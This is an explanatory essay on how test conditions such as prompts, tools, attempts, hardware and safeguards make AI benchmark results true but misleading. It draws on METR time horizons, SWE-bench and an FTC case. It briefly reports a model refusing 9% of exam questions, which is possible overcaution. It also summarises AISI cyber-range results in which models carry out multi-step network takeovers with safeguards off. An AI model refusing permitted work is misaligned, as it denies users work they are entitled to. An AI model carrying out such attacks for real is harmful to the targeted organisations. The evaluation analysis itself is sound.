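# How narrow test conditions make claims about AI capability and safety true but misleading

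## How a true test result can mislead

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that many models can take the same test. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests programming skill by giving a model real bug reports from popular software projects. A repair passes only if it fixes the failing checks without breaking any that worked before, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

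AI developers use benchmark scores to promote new models, and other companies use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Benchmarks have also steered research. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a US military speech benchmark in 1987 helped start a 25-year slump in AI funding, and strong results on an image benchmark called ImageNet ended it in 2012.

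Most published scores are accurate. In July 2024, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed several developers' announcements in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* and judged that their specific claims about benchmark performance were almost always correct. The headline claims based on those numbers were often misleading, mostly because they left out information about the results.

### What goes into a score

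Test conditions are everything about a test except the model: the tasks, prompts, tools, effort, surroundings and scoring. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

A difference in prompts alone can make a true test result misleading. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4o, it advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but the rival scores beside it came from models without that prompt. Chan points out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions.

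Tools matter more once a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own. An agent needs a scaffold, often called a harness, which is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and controls when it stops. Testing an agent therefore means testing "the harness and the model working together", in Anthropic's words. Effort covers the number of attempts, the token budget and elicitation. The token budget is the maximum amount of text the model may process in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, with better prompts, better tools or further training. The surroundings might be a simulated shop with invented customers, or a real shop.

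Scoring is easy to overlook because it seems routine. In one simulated airline test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the scoring rule counted it as a failure.

A test result describes a model together with the conditions it was tested under. Headlines usually name only the model, so readers assume the conditions, and their assumptions determine the claim's scope, meaning the range of situations they think it covers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI, asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what anyone may claim afterwards. Publishers of scores often skip this step. In September 2026, a reader of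 the published coding results could have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-6, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a wide margin. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) wrote that the reality was more complicated, and complained that developers publish such scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts, tools or sampling behind them.

### One model, three headlines

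In an invented example, a developer tests a model on fixing 100 software bugs. With no tools, the model can read the code but not run it, and it fixes 20. With a computer to run the code on, it fixes 45. When it also gets ten attempts at each bug, and a bug counts as fixed if any attempt works (a measure called pass@10), it fixes 70.

"AI model solves 70% of software faults" is true when the model gets ten attempts at each fault and the testers' automatic checks pick out the repair that works. On a single attempt, the model solves 45%. A manager who reads the claim will expect seven in ten faults to come back repaired, but may not have checks that can identify the working repair.

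The figure of 70 also doesn't show how much the faults differ in how often the model repairs them. If every fault had a 45% chance of repair on each attempt, ten attempts would repair more than 99 of the 100. They repaired 70, so the chance must vary a lot from fault to fault. Perhaps the model repairs 30 faults every time, another 40 about three times in eight, and the last 30 never, which would give 45 repairs on one attempt and about 70 on ten. Somebody with a fault from the middle group would see the model fail more often than succeed, yet the 70 counts that fault the same as one the model always repairs.

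"AI model fails on four out of five software faults" is also a true statement about the test without tools. With a computer and ten attempts, the model fixes at least 50 of the 80 faults it failed to fix in that test, but a reader will infer from the statement that most of the faults are beyond the model. That mistake does little harm in software repair. If the tasks had been breaking into computer networks, it would have hidden a danger, because attackers have computers and keep trying after a failed attempt.

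A third writer compares the first test with the last: "AI model's repair score leaps from 20% to 70%." Both scores come from the same model on the same faults, but readers will assume that the developer has built a better model. Tools account for 25 points of the increase and extra attempts for the other 25. None of the three writers mentions the 45% score, which is probably the most useful one for a programmer who wants a repair on the first try.

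### "Can" needs one setting and "cannot" needs them all

A capability claim states that a model can do something, or how well it does it. The simplest kind, such as "the model can repair this fault", is true if the model succeeds in at least one setting. A narrow test is therefore enough to establish it, provided the success is real. A success proves nothing if the scoring rule was careless or the model had already seen the answer.

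A narrow test may show that a model can do a task but conceal how often it fails. Anthropic calculates that a model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time. Even on easy questions, models are not fully consistent. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer such questions correctly every time, and the best model scored 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

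An inability claim, by contrast, states that a model cannot do something dangerous, and is offered as a reason to think the model is safe. It is true only if the model fails in every setting that matters, whatever tools, methods and effort an attacker might use. The claim that a model is safe is broader still, because it covers what the model will do as well as what it can do. In the invented test, 30 faults remained after ten attempts, and nobody knows whether a better scaffold or a hundred attempts would have reduced that number.

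Failure is also harder to interpret than success. Anthropic warns that when a strong model scores zero on a task over many attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, its automatic checks may look for a file in a place the instructions never mentioned.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that must hold before anyone can conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed the tests for it. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. Their proxy tasks must be ones that a model has to master before it could do the dangerous thing, so that failing the proxy rules out the dangerous capability. They must also have elicited the model's abilities well enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if developers can't justify these assumptions, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests.

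This standard is strict, but testers need to cover only the settings that matter, not every imaginable one. Failure at much simpler steps that a dangerous task requires is also real evidence that the model can't do the task. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that when the worry is human misuse, testers might be able to show that they have adequately elicited a model's abilities, because they can have fuller access to the model than the public. They see no clear way to show this for harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative. Inability is still harder to prove than capability, since the same ten-attempt test that proves the model can do 70 tasks leaves open whether it can do the other 30.

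### Why accurate words leave false beliefs

The philosopher H. P. Grice studied how people convey more than their sentences mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. Alan will conclude that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful, relevant, and as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. Someone who hears "some athletes smoke" concludes that not all do, because a cooperative speaker who knew that all did would have said so.

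The headline "AI model solves 70% of software faults" can be true even if the model needed ten attempts at each fault to reach that figure. Readers assume, mostly without noticing, that the writer would have mentioned it if the figure had depended on repeated attempts. They therefore wrongly conclude that an ordinary user would get 70%.

A speaker can cancel this kind of implicature by adding to the sentence, as in "some athletes smoke; indeed, all do." Adding the seven words "in at least one of ten attempts" would cancel the headline's implicature in the same way.

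Grice's theory has well-known problems. By the same reasoning, "some athletes smoke" should imply "not several", but hardly anyone hears it that way. The theory also assumes that speakers cooperate, and a developer with a product to sell has goals that the reader doesn't share. So nobody can work out from a headline alone which false belief it will produce. But people still routinely infer more than the words state, even if Grice's explanation of why they do is flawed.

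*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a plot of land that was worth far more for commercial building than for housing. The buyers secretly worked for the experimenters, and all of them planned to build commercially. When the seller asked about their plans, some buyers admitted this and some lied. Others gave a true statement that did not answer the question: "We have only ever developed residential property before."

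Of the sellers who heard the truth, 92% believed that the plan was commercial, compared with 8% of those who heard the misleading truth and 3% of those who heard the lie. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Sellers in both groups would also accept less money, an average of $46.5 million after the misleading truth and $45.2 million after the lie, compared with $53.6 million after the truth. A later online experiment, with real participants as both buyers and sellers, found a smaller effect in the same direction. When the experimenters had told buyers to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly expected housing, compared with 38% when buyers had been told to be honest.

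This paper calls for some care because Francesca Gino, one of its five authors, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who gathered the data, three of the other four state that Gino took no part in data collection for either experiment described here, and the fourth does not know. The percentages also don't carry over to headlines, because the sellers had put a direct question to a person across a table, while a newspaper reader asks nobody anything. I still expect that, as in the experiments, a true sentence can shift a reader's belief about as far as a false one.

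Paltering is deliberate by definition, but a headline can mislead without anyone intending it, just as a speaker can mislead people by not realising what "some" implies. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released better versions, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Chan thought Anthropic's choice of numbers reasonable, since outsiders struggle to keep track of a rival's updates. People who palter also tend to judge themselves leniently. In Rogers and colleagues' online experiment, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8.

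### False reports and leaked questions

False reporting and contamination can also leave a reader with the same false belief. In false reporting, the published number differs from the test result. Chan considers outright fraud rare. Contamination happens when test questions leak into a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. It is common enough to have damaged major benchmarks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, and Ganhotra treats the retirement as the most visible case of a wider problem with leaked questions and faulty answer keys.

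Repeating the test helps to tell these faults apart. If outsiders follow the stated conditions exactly and get nowhere near the published score, the report is suspect. If they reproduce the score on the old questions but get a much lower one on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, leakage is the likely cause. If the score stays about the same on fresh questions and falls only when they remove the tools or the extra attempts, the result was sound but the claim was too broad. A single score can have more than one of these faults.

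### The order of checks

It helps to check a claim in a fixed order, because failing an early check can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the tasks are unrelated to the claim, the number of attempts the model had hardly matters.

1. Write the claim out in full, with the scope an ordinary reader would give it, and decide whether it concerns a capability, an inability, safe behaviour or a comparison.
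2. Look at the tasks and prompts, and ask whether they resemble the situations in the claim.
3. Find out which tools, hardware and surroundings the model had, and whether the people in the claim would have the same.
4. Find out how hard the testers tried: the attempts, the token budget and the elicitation.
5. For an inability or safety claim, list the settings that matter and strike out those the testers covered. The claim is untested in whatever remains.
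6. For a comparison, check that both scores came from the same conditions.
7. Where the developer has not published a condition, leave that part of the claim open instead of assuming the usual case.

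## Checking which tasks and prompts were tested

A benchmark's name often suggests a wider range of tasks than the benchmark contains. Vals AI, a company that tests models, labels one benchmark "Real software engineering tasks" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, and ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97% as of September 2026. The tasks are real, but they all come from 12 open-source Python projects, as OpenAI explained when it stopped using the benchmark. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence of how well Opus 5 designs a new program or works in another language. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in four languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

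Some tasks don't require the ability in the benchmark's name. MMMU asks questions about charts, maps and diagrams, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* warns that a model can guess or infer many of the answers without seeing the image. The same announcement shows how much results for "long context", the ability to use very long texts, depend on the task. GPT-4.1 consistently found one small piece of information hidden in up to a million tokens of text, but it scored 61.7% when it had to trace connections through a network described in the text. OpenAI pointed out that few real tasks are as simple as finding one obvious item.

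These examples can't show how common the mismatch is. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the subject, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine. His judgement is about the whole field, so a reader still has to check each benchmark separately.

If the makers have published the tasks, the simplest check is to read about ten of them, picked at random. These will usually show the kind of work tested, the language used and how much help the instructions give. It also helps to list the situations a reader would expect the claim to cover, and to look for any that are missing from the tasks.

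Prompts need the same check, in both safety and capability tests. A real user may type one vague sentence where the test supplies a full specification. Small differences in wording matter less than they used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Only two of the four told the model to think step by step. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. Prompts can have a larger effect when a model works as an agent.

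### When tasks are missing

Developers don't always run a whole benchmark. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, it disclosed in a footnote that it had left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they would not run on its systems.

A reader can calculate the largest effect such a gap could have on a score. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477 problems it attempts, or 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set is 334 out of 500, or 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, its score is 357 out of 500, or 71.4%. The range is always 4.6 percentage points wide, because 23 is 4.6% of 500. For a model with a high score, most of the range lies below the published figure, because failing the missing problems would lower the score more than solving them would raise it.

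The technology site Beebom reported published scores of 69.1% for o3 and 63.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On all 500 problems, o3 would have scored between about 65.9% and 70.5%, depending on how it did on the 23 missing problems. If Google ran the full set, those problems can't account for o3's lead, although other differences between the two tests might. The same gap could decide the ranking near the top of the scale, where the three best models on Vals AI's list scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. If the leader had skipped 23 problems, nobody could tell from those scores which model was best.

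These limits are the worst and best cases, and the true effect is probably much smaller. Leaving out a few problems was fairly common, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems for GPT-5 too, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before running all of them in later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16 and expects a negligible effect.

The reason problems were left out matters as much as how many were. OpenAI used the same fixed set of 477 problems for all its runs, and a problem that won't run on a company's computers isn't necessarily one its model would fail. If a developer dropped problems after seeing the results, readers should assume that the true score is close to the lower limit.

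OpenAI handled the same issue better in its GPT-4.1 announcement, also in April 2025. It listed the 23 missing problems by name and said the model's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if they counted as failures. With the list, outsiders can look up how other models did on those problems. They can also see that the missing problems are unevenly spread, with seven of the 23 coming from one project, the plotting library Matplotlib. For o3, OpenAI gave the number of missing problems but did not list them or give the lower score.

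Readers can sometimes use arithmetic to find an undisclosed gap in testing. One run through 500 problems can only produce a multiple of 0.2%, so a score of 69.1% must come from a different number of problems or from an average over several runs. A reader who sees such a score can check the footnotes for an explanation.

### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Missing tasks usually change a score by a few points. Testing on the wrong kind of material can distort it far more, as a case the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in 2025 shows. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its customers were mainly advertisers, marketers, students and other writers.

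The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the tool to a free model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. They designed it to detect machine-written academic text and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023) reported an accuracy of 98.2% on academic text.

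The students had also published results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC alleged that Workado had relied on the academic result alone and had never tested the tool on the kind of writing its customers submitted. Workado also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4 in its advertisements, although the students had used only ChatGPT to produce training text.

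The FTC was then itself imprecise about a test condition. The model caught 53.2% of AI-written texts, but in its press release the FTC gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and an official said that the product did no better than a coin toss. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half the human-written texts, whereas the model correctly passed about 96% of them if the 53.2% and the 74.5% come from one test with equal numbers of each. The FTC was more precise in its complaint, where it compared the tool to a coin toss for someone checking whether their own AI-written marketing copy would be detected, which is a fair comparison.

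Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC says that, besides overstating a true result, Workado falsely advertised that the tool's training included blog posts and Wikipedia. The final order bars the company from claiming accuracy without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". Few marketers would have paid $49 a month for a tool advertised as 98% accurate on research abstracts, but the students' results would have supported that claim.

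### Tasks that a computer can score

Workado's mismatch was easy to find once somebody looked up the model. A test is harder to judge when its makers chose the tasks carefully and described the limits, but people apply the results well beyond those limits. The best-known case is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

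METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and an automatic check for success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For the other tasks, it uses estimated times. It runs each model six times on every task, with limits on time and tokens that can affect the result.

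Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and on 20% of tasks four times as long.

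The name often misleads people. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

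METR first titled its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A later version has a narrower title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which more accurately describes what METR measured.

Even within software, automatic scoring limits which tasks can be used. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the METR paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Each task needs an answer in a fixed form, which leaves less room for judgement. None involves other people or AI agents. Few penalise a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how many such features of real work they had. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been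 the headline result. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 30% is out of date, but the objection to the choice of headline still has force.

Tests with automatic scoring can also mislead, because developers train models on tasks that a computer can check. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that such a test will overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work.

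When METR applied the method outside software, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The same METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### How much the criticisms matter

Witkin's harshest criticism is of the human times. METR had about three successful human attempts per task in HCAST, which supplied most of the original tasks. It recruited people largely through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed and success. These recruits didn't know the projects they worked on. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for somebody who knows the work, and suggests treating them as the times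 of a new hire or a freelancer. A manager with an experienced team can therefore expect a model to replace less of that team's time than the horizon implies.

METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. If every human completion time were too long by the same factor, all the horizons would shrink but would still double at the same rate. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform, because experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. In that case, the real growth would be slower.

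A reanalysis supports METR on most of this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treated the human times in several different ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. The evidence is also thinnest for the long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

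Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always make tasks harder for an AI by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

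In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

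A model with a horizon of 24 hours would have about an even chance of completing self-contained, mostly software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 24 hours. That would be a remarkable result, but "AI can now do three days of human work" would be a poor summary of it. Progress has also sped up since the original paper, which reported that horizons doubled about every seven months. In the nine months after it came out, horizons grew about sixfold, according to METR, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

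The main dispute is how far METR's results apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Those horizons were estimated by converting a different index of AI ability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. But a gap of that size is plausible, because METR's own results vary so much between fields.

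### What makes a sample defensible

Every test has to sample. METR has to trade realism and variety against the cost of building tasks and paying people to attempt them, and a test of all human work would never be finished. Leaving things out is therefore a fair objection to a benchmark only when the testers chose the sample badly or somebody applied the result to things the sample can't represent.

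To make a sample defensible, testers should state clearly what it is a sample of, such as "bug reports in popular Python projects". They should choose tasks by a rule they set before seeing any scores, and publish the rule and any exceptions. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. That keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the success rate on such tasks is not an estimate of how often models succeed at everyday work.

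The sample also has to be large enough for the claim. If a model scores 70% on 500 randomly drawn tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about 4 points either way. Claims of near-perfect reliability need a much larger sample. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

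A larger sample of the same kind of text doesn't show how a model handles other kinds. Sivesind and Winje could have tested their detector on a million more abstracts without learning how it handled an advertisement. They learned that by testing it on other kinds of text, which is the best evidence for a broader claim. If the score holds up on the new material, the claim can widen to include it. If the score falls from 98% to 75%, the claim should name the material on which the model scored 98%.

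## Checking the tools, hardware and surroundings

Even when the tasks match the claim, the model may have had more help in the test than it will have elsewhere, or less. Readers can check which tools it could use, what hardware it ran on, how much time it had, and which real-world obstacles the testers left out.

### Scores with and without tools

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces part of the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests and risks). In the test with tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also work through up to 3 million tokens by condensing its earlier work.

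The model scored 56.8% when it had to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning, and 64.7% when it could use a search engine and a computer. A company that plans to use the model should look at the score that matches whether the model will have web access.

Web access also lets a model look up the answers, since people discuss well-known benchmarks online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check every transcript for answers copied from such sources, and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. A score achieved with tools is much less trustworthy if the testers took no such precautions.

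Scores with and without tools are easy to mix up. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 59.0% without tools, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The newer model was therefore about 2 points better without tools, but it would look almost 6 points worse if compared with Mythos Preview's 64.7%.

On some benchmarks, tools make a far larger difference. GDP.pdf has 100 prompts about real PDF documents, and Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them without tools. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model reached 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with tools for running Python code.

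Results also depend on whether the model can access the running system it is testing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes how the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. The model did worse without the running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A test that provides only source code may therefore underestimate an attacker who can also probe the live system.

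Testers sometimes have a good reason to withhold tools. The consultancy Booz Allen made each model issue commands one at a time with no supporting software, because it wanted to measure the model alone. But real attackers use whatever software helps them. Adding a cheap program erased Booz Allen's ranking of the models, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

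### Six points from a bigger machine

The computer makes little difference to a multiple-choice exam, but an agent that writes and runs programs can run out of memory halfway through a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much this affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes through a computer's command line.

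Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran each task in a container, a sealed-off share of a computer, and its system shut the container down as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount. The official leaderboard's system lets a task exceed its allowance for a while. Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the leaderboard's, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test machinery. Most of these faults were unrelated to the model's ability.

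To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. It kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. If resources made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Adding resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes, which made the test more reliable without making it easier. Failures of the test infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

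Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from solutions that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

In one task, for instance, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need no packages. The task therefore favors using little memory when the limit is strict and making good use of a large machine when it is generous. Either is reasonable to test, but the score alone doesn't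 show which one the testers measured.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark whose tasks need less memory. It ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory.

It advises doubting any lead of less than 3 percentage points until the testers have published their setups and the setups match. Moderate changes in resources moved the Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and the ordinary margin of error adds another 1 or 2. This rule of thumb is based mostly on one benchmark, and Anthropic tested only its own models rigorously. The 3-point threshold is probably too high for tasks that need little memory, and it is too low when one developer enforced a strict resource limit and its rival had none, since that difference alone changed the score by 6 points.

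Scores can also depend on when a test is run. Anthropic's staff noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when many people are using them, though they didn't measure this effect. A developer can reserve machines for its own tests. Outside testers can't easily do that, but they can at least repeat the test on several days.

The time a model takes also limits who can expect the published result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 65 at its maximum setting on an index that combines several benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is the highest score of 74 models, but each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. A customer service desk that needs a reply within a minute will have to use a faster setting, to which the score of 65 doesn't apply.

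### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, limit what a deployed model will do. Testers often switch them off to find out the most a model could do, but have to leave them on if the claim is about what the public can get from the model.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. A hacking score for Mythos 5.2 is therefore good evidence of what the underlying model can do, but poor evidence of what a Fable user could get it to do.

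Safeguards can also affect tests unrelated to misuse. In outside testing, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. When it refuses, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted those substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures. A customer who will get the substitute answers can reasonably use the first ranking, although it describes the two models combined.

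### Hacking tests with nobody defending

Obstacles missing from a test can matter more than its hardware, and hacking tests are the clearest example. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

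Ranges are useful because real attacks require many steps in a row, on many machines. Short hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, and their results can differ from those on ranges. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old Anthropic model on short tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on the ranges.

The original study tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none got past step 22 of The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack, while the original study estimated 14.

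AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, another saved version of the same model. It completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The change from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave this checkpoint to its partners, so the later figure is the better guide to the model they were using.

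"AI takes over a company network" describes these results accurately but leaves out how easy the network was to attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. The network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often have. The model also was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

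The missing penalty matters because AI attackers have tended to be easy to notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks by the models of early 2026 as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on different ranges, also found that they left warning signs when they faced defences. The model in The Last Ones could carry on after setting off any number of alarms, whereas an intruder at a company with a security team may lose access within minutes of setting one off.

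Still, many small organisations have nobody watching their alerts. For them, a range without defenders is fairly realistic, and three completions in ten attempts is alarming.

### Failing before the part that matters

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower. A reader could easily have concluded that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment.

AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. To reach the industrial controls, an attacker first has to get through ordinary office-style computer systems, and the model got stuck in those. An attacker who already had a way past the office systems would have started at the industrial controls, which the test barely covered.

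The newer checkpoint then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so the reassuring reading would soon have been out of date as well. When a test consists of steps in a fixed order, it provides almost no evidence about the steps after the one where the model stopped, unless the testers also start some runs from a later point.

### What happens when the network has defences

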